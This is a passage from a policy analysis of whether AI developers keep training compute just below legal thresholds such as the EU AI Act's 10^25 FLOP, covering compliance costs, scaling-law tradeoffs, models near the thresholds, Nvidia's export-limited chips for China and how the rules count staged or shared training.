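The most detailed estimate for the EU is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. It puts the cost of compliance for a model at 10^25 FLOP at about €980,000, or 0.42% of a €234 million investment. Roughly €480,000 of that pays five extra staff to evaluate the model for four months, €138,000 pays for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 covers documentation and quality management. For a model at 10^26 FLOP, the same method gives about €1.4 million, so ten times the compute raises the cost by less than half. The threshold is therefore a notch, because a developer incurs most of the cost as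 soon as a model reaches it.

The estimate is old and probably incomplete. It is based on a draft article from the European Parliament instead of the final Act, and it has no separate item for reporting incidents or protecting the model against theft. The Future Society was also arguing for binding rules and called the costs negligible. The percentage it gave is small partly because the €234 million includes chips that the developer can use again. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros. The estimated €980,000 would be about 3% of the cost of a €30 million run.

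Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost of complying with California's SB 53. The closest is for New York's RAISE Act, in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart asked several language models to read the June 2025 version of the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. These figures are guesses, and the legislature has since changed the bill.

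Official figures can be doubtful too. For a proposed federal reporting rule under President Biden's executive order, the government expected a burden of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each for 15 companies. Industry groups replied that this was much too low, according to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

None of these estimates includes the cost of delay, disclosure or fines. Delay could easily be the largest of the three, since an unprepared company could lose months. A well-prepared one may lose no time, because the EU doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release and a developer can do some of the evaluation during training. Disclosure matters most to a company that would prefer to keep its methods and known risks private.

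Only companies that break the rules are fined, but more rules apply to a company that crosses the threshold, so it runs a greater risk of a fine. For a firm with an annual turnover of €50 million, the EU maximum of €15 million would be 30% of turnover. A 5% chance of that fine would add €750,000 to the expected cost of crossing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) argues that high compliance costs tempt firms to get around the Act and that heavy fines push them to do so within the letter of the law, but it reports little documented avoidance so far.

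### What a smaller training run loses

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of training. A well-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain no matter how large the model or how long the training, because text is never fully predictable.

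The table shows the formula's results for the two developers, assuming the second shrinks its model and data in the same proportion.

| Preferred run | Run just below 10^25 FLOP | Cut in compute | Rise in predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 24 trillion tokens (1.01 × 10^25) | 70 billion parameters, 23 trillion tokens | 4% | 0.0009 |
| 300 billion parameters, 27.8 trillion tokens (5.0 × 10^25) | 134 billion parameters, 12.4 trillion tokens | 80% | 0.034 |

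The large cut does nearly 40 times as much damage as the small one. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so these numbers extrapolate far beyond their data. The exact values could well be wrong, but the large cut would very likely still do much more damage.

Prediction error is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two models in the same family that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with different amounts of compute. The Pro model uses 49 billion parameters per token and learned from 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Flash model uses 13 billion parameters per token and learned from 32 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With 74% less compute, Flash scored 88.7 to Pro's 90.1 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only 30.1 to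 Pro's 55.2 on a test of short factual questions.

A developer that cuts training compute deeply may therefore end up with a model that performs nearly as well on reasoning but much worse on factual knowledge. The difference in knowledge may not be due to compute alone, though, because Pro also has more than five times as many total parameters. Most of them are inactive for any given token, but they give it more room to store facts.

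The developer with the 4% cut also saves money on training. If its run costs €30 million, the last trillion tokens account for about €1.2 million. A developer that had planned to stop at 24 trillion tokens presumably thought the last trillion was only just worth that cost. After counting the savings, it loses almost nothing by leaving those tokens out, and it gains by avoiding €980,000 of duties.

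### How far above the threshold the temptation reaches

The two sides can be compared by expressing both in time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a developer that cuts its training compute to a fifth falls a year behind, while a 4% cut puts it about ten days behind.

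Suppose the duties cost a developer as much as falling m months behind. It then gains by stopping at the threshold if its preferred run is smaller than

C = 10^25 × 5^(m/12)

To convert money into months, the table uses an invented figure, €2 million in lost sales for each month behind.

| Cost of the duties | In months | Largest run worth cutting |
|---|---|---|
| €980,000 and no delay | 0.5 | 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP |
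| €980,000 and a four-month delay | 4.5 | 1.83 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The equivalent of a year's delay | 12 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

A developer has reason to stay below the threshold if its preferred run is slightly above it, or perhaps up to twice the threshold if the duties would seriously delay the developer. A developer that wants 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have reason to stay below only if it expected the duties to be as burdensome as losing a whole year.

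The range also matters less to a fast-growing company. If the compute it uses per training run grows fivefold a year, it passes from 1.0 to 1.83 × 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months and trains at most one model in that time. A company whose computing budget is nearly flat could face the same choice with every model for years.

### Who is near the thresholds in 2026

The largest companies aren't training just below the thresholds. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one.

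Smaller companies are much closer to the threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP puts six between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25: Mistral Large from France, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Zhipu's GLM-4 from China, Aramco's Metabrain from Saudi Arabia, and Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 from the United States. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was a little below the threshold, at 7.9 × 10^24. Some of these estimates are rough, and Epoch thought 22 more models were below the threshold but couldn't be sure.

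The clearest case from 2026 is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its training used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 97% of the EU threshold, not counting the later stages. Being that close doesn't show that DeepSeek meant to stay below the threshold.

Other developers with published figures don't need to limit training to stay below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Italian model described in *EngGPT2* (2026) took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 1/175 of the threshold, and the larger of the two models in *Thomson* (2026) took 4.6 × 10^23, about 1/22. Both papers note that the EU's systemic-risk duties don't apply. A European developer is therefore tempted to stay just below the threshold only if it's large enough to train near 10^25 FLOP, as Mistral is.

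Many Chinese and open-model companies have far less computing power than the leading American companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A tenth of the largest known training run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold but below the American one. Some of these companies may already use too much compute to be tempted to stay below the EU threshold.

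Open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, have an extra reason to stay below the EU threshold. Yew and colleagues note that the Act waives some duties for open-source general-purpose models, but not for those with systemic risk. An open-source developer that crosses the threshold takes on the new duties and also loses the waiver.

More companies will soon face the American threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But a small company gains less by staying below 10^26 FLOP, because most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The EU's presumption has no revenue test, so a small company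 has more reason to stay below the EU's compute threshold.

### Getting more from the same compute

Better methods let a developer stay below a threshold while giving up less performance. DeepSeek's next small model (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026) uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token, at most a third as many as V4-Pro, but DeepSeek found its performance "fully on par" with V4-Pro's and attributed this partly to better selection of training data. If the new model was trained on a similar number of tokens, it needed less than a third of the compute.

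Evidence from the wider market supports this. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, although many open-weight developers have much less compute.

A developer that stops at 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP may use better methods to match last year's larger models and still fall behind a competitor that combines the same methods with five times the compute. Better methods can also make a small run the best choice on cost alone, in which case the developer gives up nothing by staying below the threshold.

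A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by having the model use more compute on each question. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash gets results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks when it has a larger "thinking budget", meaning it writes more intermediate steps before answering. Flash still trails Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no regime with a training-compute threshold attaches duties to the compute a model uses when answering.

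This extra thinking also takes compute. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so the compute saved by training the 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion fewer tokens would cover about three trillion tokens of extra thinking. A popular service could use that up and would then need more compute for as long as customers used the model. The trade is better for a company with few users.

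### Why staying below may not be enough

Exceeding the EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Training compute is just one of the seven criteria it considers, which also include benchmark results and the number of business users. A capable, widely used model trained with 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP would be an obvious candidate, and if it were designated, its developer would have given up some training with no regulatory benefit.

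It is unclear how likely that is in practice. The Act's test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. A developer just above the threshold could cite a gap like that to rebut the presumption, just as one below it could to argue against designation. A company at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore prefer to finish training, notify the Commission and argue that its model is an exception.

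Designation also has gaps. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examined a biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP that might lower the barriers to making bioweapons. The paper concluded that the Act doesn't seem to allow the model to be classified as posing systemic risk, because of ambiguities in its text and the Commission's narrow guidelines on general-purpose models. That gap wouldn't help the maker of an ordinary chatbot, which is plainly general-purpose.

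Customers might also give a developer a reason to cross the threshold. A bank or hospital could prefer a supplier that has evaluated its model under the EU rules, and might pay more for the documentation. But the market shows little sign of this. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of AI systems. Axios attributed the shift to low prices. This shows that many buyers care a great deal about cost, though not that these models break any rules.

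### A stock can fall, but a training total can't

A depot operator who cuts stock to 1,249 tonnes can increase it again if business picks up. The operator makes this choice repeatedly and can correct a mistake by sending out a few lorries.

A developer can't undo its training in the same way. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* says a developer stays covered for a model even if its later compute use drops below the threshold.

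The developer therefore has to plan the shorter run in advance. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to the parameters near the end of a run, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes such a schedule. If a company notices at 23 trillion tokens that it is about to cross the threshold and stops, it misses part of this final stage, and the model could lose more performance than the scaling law predicts. A company that planned for 23 trillion from the start would lose much less. An AI developer can choose the size of a run before starting it, just as a new hog farm can choose its size before building the barn.

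Planning can't remove all the uncertainty about how much compute a training run will use. DeepSeek reports that its training sometimes became unstable and that it had to resume from an earlier point. Repeating that work uses compute, so a developer that wants to be sure of staying below the threshold has to leave a margin for it.

A model's total training compute can also rise after release. The 70-billion-parameter model that stopped at 23 trillion tokens has about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP left before it reaches the EU threshold, enough for another 0.8 trillion tokens. If the company keeps training that model, it will soon have to choose again between stopping and crossing the threshold.

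## Have AI companies been seen working just below a threshold?

Apertus, a language model from Swiss public research institutions, has 70 billion parameters, like the model in the last example. Its developers also stopped training it below the EU threshold. *Apertus* (2025) reports total training compute of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the 10^25 threshold. Training on another seven trillion tokens would have taken the total past the threshold.

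The developers don't seem to have limited the training on purpose. They had planned to train on 9 trillion tokens but extended the run to 15 trillion, two-thirds more. They say a tight schedule left them no time to work out the best training settings for a model of that size.

Hardware was also a limit. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the main run took roughly three months and over 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) on Alps, a supercomputer shared with other scientists. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken about six more weeks at the same average pace.

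A 2026 update brought Apertus closer to the threshold. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model on about 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. The published speeds and token counts imply about 1.1 × 10^24 extra FLOP, for a total of roughly 7.8 × 10^24 before the final fine-tuning stages. Two more updates of that size would bring the total to about 10^25.

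The team ended this run at 78% of a legal threshold, before the model had gone through all the image and audio material. That is one reason it did worse than the smaller model on several tests. The threshold is an unlikely reason for the early stop, because the smaller model trained on 4 trillion extra tokens, and if the larger one had done the same, its total would still have been below the threshold, at about 8.8 × 10^24. A more ordinary explanation is that the team shared its machine, Alps. For about two weeks another project needed all of it, and training could continue only at night and on weekends.

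The Apertus team also voluntarily published a document on transparency and copyright under the EU's Code of Practice, which the Swiss National AI Institute hasn't signed, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The team could still have wanted to avoid the heavier systemic-risk duties, but nothing in its account of its training decisions suggests that it did.

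### Other models below 10^25 FLOP

*EngGPT2* and *Thomson* both state that their models are below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but neither model came close to it. *EngGPT2* puts the cost of training the Italian model at about €500,000. At the same cost per operation, a run at the threshold would have cost about €88 million, so budget alone would explain the size of the actual run. For the larger *Thomson* model, the paper also calculates that the chips could have done 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP if they had run at full speed throughout training, which is only 7% of the threshold.

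The table lists five models whose training compute was between half the threshold and the full threshold. These are known examples, not a complete count. The totals for Llama and Qwen are calculated from the number of parameters and tokens.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 79% |
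| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 67% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | July 2026 | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 97% |

Four of the five models have about 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens. This size is popular partly because customers can run such a model on modest hardware. Apertus 1.5, for example, fits on a single chip with 96 gigabytes of memory after compression. Any model of this size with that much training data ends up at 60 to 80% of the threshold, whether or not its developer is trying to stay below it. This makes deliberate avoidance hard to identify, as standard barn sizes did in the hog study.

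DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only one of the five that is very close to the threshold, and it may be above it. The figure leaves out the later stages of training, and if those count and added more than about 3%, the total is above 10^25. A company determined to stay below would probably have left more room.

### Too few models for a bunching test

Before the EU duties began in August 2025, there was no obvious gap just above the 10^25 threshold, which is where a bunching study would look for one. Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the threshold, including the six between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 described earlier. If the models between 10^25 and 10^26 had been spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only two or three would have been in that band.

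Those six developers may have had little reason to avoid the threshold, since the duties hadn't started. The same comparison for models released since August 2025 would be more informative. But a list of models above the threshold can't show whether unusually many fall just below it, and the three recent models in the table are too few to show a pattern.

Researchers have even less to compare at 10^26. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) put the number of public models above 10^26 at two in April 2025, compared with about 30 above 10^25. When California's law took effect in January 2026, researchers had hardly any earlier models near its threshold to use as a baseline.

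When counts are small, it is hard to tell deliberate avoidance from chance. Suppose a smooth distribution predicts five models a year between half the threshold and the threshold, and three developers cut their training runs to get into that range, raising the count to eight. If the true average were still five, chance alone would produce eight or more models in about 13% of years. The hog study limited this problem by leaving out states with few farms.

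Errors in the estimates can hide a real cluster. Suppose the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, as often too high as too low. A model that used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would then have about a 47% chance of appearing above 10^25. Nearly half of a cluster at that level would appear above the threshold, filling the gap that should be there.

Developers could realistically make an error of that size even when they do the calculation themselves. *Thomson*'s developers got a total about 2.2 times as high when they used measured chip efficiency for each stage as when they assumed a uniform 30%. Neither total was near the threshold, so the choice made no legal difference, but it would have for a model at 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

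Many developers publish too little for a good estimate of their training compute. Of the 70 notable base models from 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44. The official EU paperwork helps little, because the Commission's template covers the amount of training data but not the compute. In its summary for Apertus, the Swiss institute reported 17 trillion tokens, which with 70 billion parameters gives about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth less than the total from the training logs. It could instead have ticked the box for "more than 10 trillion tokens", which has no upper limit.

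When developers don't publish these details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. This method is poor at detecting models kept just below a threshold, because a developer that stayed below by using better methods would have a model that scores like a larger one. The estimate could then put the model above the threshold.

Secrecy could also create a false cluster of models just below the threshold. A developer just below it has a reason to publish its total, because the figure shows that the extra duties don't apply, while one just above may prefer not to. A database of published totals would then overrepresent models below the threshold even if nobody had changed a training run. Regulators also rely on self-reported numbers under all the existing compute rules, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

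The before-and-after comparison that worked for hog farms is also harder for AI, because the kind of model near a fixed threshold changes quickly. In 2023 the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model at 10^25 was within a factor of five of the frontier. The largest known training run is now about 50 times the threshold. Models at 10^25 used to come from leading companies but now usually come from smaller ones, which may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the law.

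Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. That many models might be enough for a rough test if developers publish their totals, although recent data will always be incomplete because the database lags behind releases by several months. For this reason, Kumar and Manning left out 2024 when they fitted their model in April 2025.

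There are already signs that many developers will cross the EU threshold rather than stay below it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. A developer that expects the threshold to rise soon might delay a large training run, but that is different from keeping its models small.

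### GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI might appear to have cut GPT-5's training to avoid regulation. Each earlier version of GPT used more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Training has a long first stage, pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and a shorter second stage, post-training, in which it learns to be useful. For most models, pre-training had taken about 100 times as much compute as post-training. In 2024, researchers found post-training methods that taught models to reason through problems before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods allowed a developer to cut pre-training compute to a tenth and get the same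 performance.

In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pre-training. Its total spending would fall by 89%, from $202 million to $22 million, and the example involves no legal reason for the cut.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and the result would probably have been better still. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more time, experiments and specialised training data than OpenAI had. The delay would have hurt OpenAI because it faced competition. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, though Epoch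 AI wasn't sure how much that mattered.

These are an outside group's inferences, and neither model's training total is public. But the legal timing also makes it unlikely that OpenAI was avoiding a threshold. No American compute threshold was in force when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, because the federal order had been revoked and the state laws came later. The EU duties had just begun, but their threshold of 10^25 FLOP was low for a company of OpenAI's size. By Transformer's figures, GPT-4 had already used roughly that much in 2023.

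OpenAI's total use of compute wasn't shrinking either. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that pays for experiments, which aren't included in the compute total for the final training run, so the final run can shrink even as the overall research effort grows.

Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6, would use more compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to apply the new methods at a larger scale. A company trying to stay below a fixed threshold would not plan such an increase. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, and their total training compute would be a good test of the prediction.

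### Models that developers train but don't release

A law could also discourage companies from releasing large models, even if it doesn't lead them to train smaller ones. Kumar and Manning caution that the rules could make releasing covered models less attractive, in which case their forecasts would be too high. They give no example of a company that has held back a model for this reason.

Withholding models from the EU market would affect the data differently from cutting training runs to stay below the threshold. Suppose ten companies each want to train a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^25. If four of them cut their runs to 0.97 × 10^25, the data would have four more models below the threshold and four fewer above it. If the four trained their models as planned but kept them for internal use, there would be four fewer above the threshold and no more below it. If they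 released the models everywhere except in the EU, a worldwide database would show no difference.

A bunching study measures only the first of these. The second could matter more for safety, since a company can use a powerful model internally for research or coding without the public knowing it exists.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest case of an AI company working just below a threshold concerns chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to have a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is

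score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992. Its connection to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

Nvidia only had to change one of them, so it made a version called the A800 with the same processing score but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 the company told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test for reduced export control and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In 2023 Nvidia cut the connection on its newer H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold that version in China as the H800.

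In this case, Nvidia stated the purpose of the change, which no AI developer has done for a training run in any of the cases above. Nvidia also has a matching product on each side of the threshold, so anyone can see exactly what it altered.

The slower connection hindered training but did not prevent it. Large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and chips with slow connections spend more time waiting. Engineers can partly compensate by rearranging the work so that the chips exchange less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, according to its technical report of December 2024.

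### The performance-density rule

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on connection speed from its limits, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. Both the A800 and the H800 then needed one.

A limit on the score alone would have left another way around the rule. A buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones, each below 4,800. The department therefore added a measure called performance density:

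performance density = score / chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip now also needed a licence if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. The H100 scores about 15,800 and has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If Nvidia had divided the design into four equal chips, each would have scored about 3,950, below 4,800. But all four would still have needed a licence, because each would also have had a quarter of the area, leaving the density at about 19.4.

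This is an anti-splitting provision for hardware. Dividing a chip doesn't change its density, so nobody has to add up a buyer's chips or prove what the seller intended. The provision has a lower limit of 1,600, so it wouldn't cover an H100 divided into ten equal parts, which would score about 1,580 each. But a buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which makes training slower and more expensive.

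The department also set lower limits for less powerful chips, covering those with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping these chips to China, and the government could object. Nvidia designed three new chips for China, and its specifications for them are as follows.

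| Chip | Score | Performance density | Limit it stayed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

Each of the three chips is below a different limit and within 4% of it. Three chips are far too few for a statistical test, but the pattern is hard to explain by chance, especially since the company had already said it designed a chip to meet the previous limits.

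The H20 was much weaker than the H100 at arithmetic but had faster memory, which matters a lot when a model answers questions. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Developers who keep their AI models below 10^25 FLOP face a similar risk, because the Commission can still designate those models.

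The government then relaxed its position. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department set new limits in January 2026, under which it would consider licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, was well below both limits.

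### From chips to training runs

Nvidia's conduct shows that an AI company will design a product around a legal threshold when enough money depends on it. This doesn't show that developers do the same with training runs, because the incentives are so different. Nvidia couldn't sell a chip above the limit in China without a licence, whereas a developer that crosses the EU threshold can still sell its model in Europe. The duties might cost the developer around €1 million, while the change to the H20's status cost Nvidia thousands of times as much.

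Chips are also easier to check than training runs, because Nvidia publishes chip specifications and buyers can test them, while only the developer can observe a training run directly. Avoidance by developers could be common without leaving evidence as clear as the A800, though that is less likely because the duties cost little to meet.

The export limits also affect training runs by making it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On the same 2,048 chips, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have taken about five and a half months. A Chinese model may therefore fall just below the threshold because its developer ran out of chips or time, even if the developer didn't know about the AI Act.

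## What stops an AI developer from dividing a training run to escape the rules?

The AI Act counts all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so a developer can't avoid the EU threshold by dividing a training run between data centres. If a developer used 4 × 10^24 FLOP in each of three data centres, none would reach the threshold alone, but the model's total of 1.2 × 10^25 would exceed it. Seveso duties, by contrast, depend on the amount stored at each site, so a company with 1,350 tonnes of fertiliser can avoid them by keeping it in three towns.

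The same is true in California and New York, where the thresholds also apply to the model. New York's law applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a company that offers its model in New York can't avoid the law by training it elsewhere.

Where a training run takes place would matter under a rule that applied to each data centre, cluster of chips or cloud customer, because each might account for only part of the run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that a developer could spread a large run over many small sites at extra cost. Such a rule would therefore need a way to add up the parts of the run.

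A developer could also try to split the training between stages, between companies, or between a large model and a smaller one that learns from it. The laws prevent some of these splits better than others.

### Dividing a run into stages

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and then trains it with another 2 × 10^24. Article 51 of the AI Act applies the threshold to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this total includes the computation used for all methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of data).

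The words "prior to deployment" leave room to argue that training after release doesn't count. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later does to it, before or after release, is development of the same model. This includes work others do on the provider's behalf. On that reading, the company in the example has a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and must notify the Commission.

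The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that relied on the narrower reading would risk a fine.

A provider also can't wait until the model crosses the threshold to notify the Commission. The Commission expects it to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify if the estimate is above 10^25. If the estimate is below that, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use, and notify once it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. Seveso is similarly forward-looking, since it counts the largest amount likely to be present.

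California's law also adds the stages together. The text of SB 53, reproduced as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, a model tries different answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. New York's amended law has the same wording. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, this later training could push a model across the threshold even if the original run did not.

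In the EU, the later stages of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training therefore count, and they could take the model past 10^25 FLOP.

### What goes into the EU count

Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out.

| The provider should count | The provider need not count |
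|---|---|
| Any training that directly changes the model's parameters | Tests that only measure the model, such as safety evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data it discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters it merges into this one or builds on | Training a larger model that this one learns from |
| | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |

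The rule on private synthetic data can make a real difference. Take the 70-billion-parameter model that stopped at 23 trillion tokens, with a total of 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one trillion of those tokens were synthetic, and the developer used a model of the same size to generate ten trillion and kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the extra compute is

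2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is then about 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the developer had to count only the tokens it kept, the total would be 0.98 × 10^25, just below it.

The developer could exclude all of this extra compute by making the data public. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because people may be unable to tell it from other public data. Most companies would be reluctant to give competitors useful training data, but a developer that publishes its data anyway would lose nothing.

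The guidelines also let a provider use any method of estimation if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports a total of 0.99 × 10^25, the true total could therefore be almost 1.29 × 10^25. The provider must document its method and assumptions, and would struggle to defend a method it had chosen because it gave a low answer. Even so, this margin is much looser than the Seveso rule, under which one tonne can change a depot's status.

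### When another company continues the training

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

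The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a third of the original model's training compute as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so a third would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A company that makes such a large change to a model with systemic risk takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the new version.

The test leaves a gap for models that start just below the threshold. Suppose company A trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company B downloads it and adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.15 × 10^25, over the threshold. B used less than a third of A's compute, so by the rough test B isn't the provider of a new model. A isn't responsible for the extra compute either, because B didn't act on its behalf. Neither company appears to have systemic-risk duties.

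If B had added 3.5 × 10^24, it would have exceeded the one-third threshold and would then have had to count the compute behind the parameters it started with, for a total of 1.25 × 10^25. The largest model that could escape the rules this way therefore starts just below 10^25 and ends at about 1.33 × 10^25. The Commission could still treat B as the provider if the change in the model's abilities were large enough, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

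A and B are in much the same position as the two independent companies with 700 tonnes of fertiliser on either side of a fence. In both cases the combined quantity is above the threshold, but no single company is responsible for all of it.

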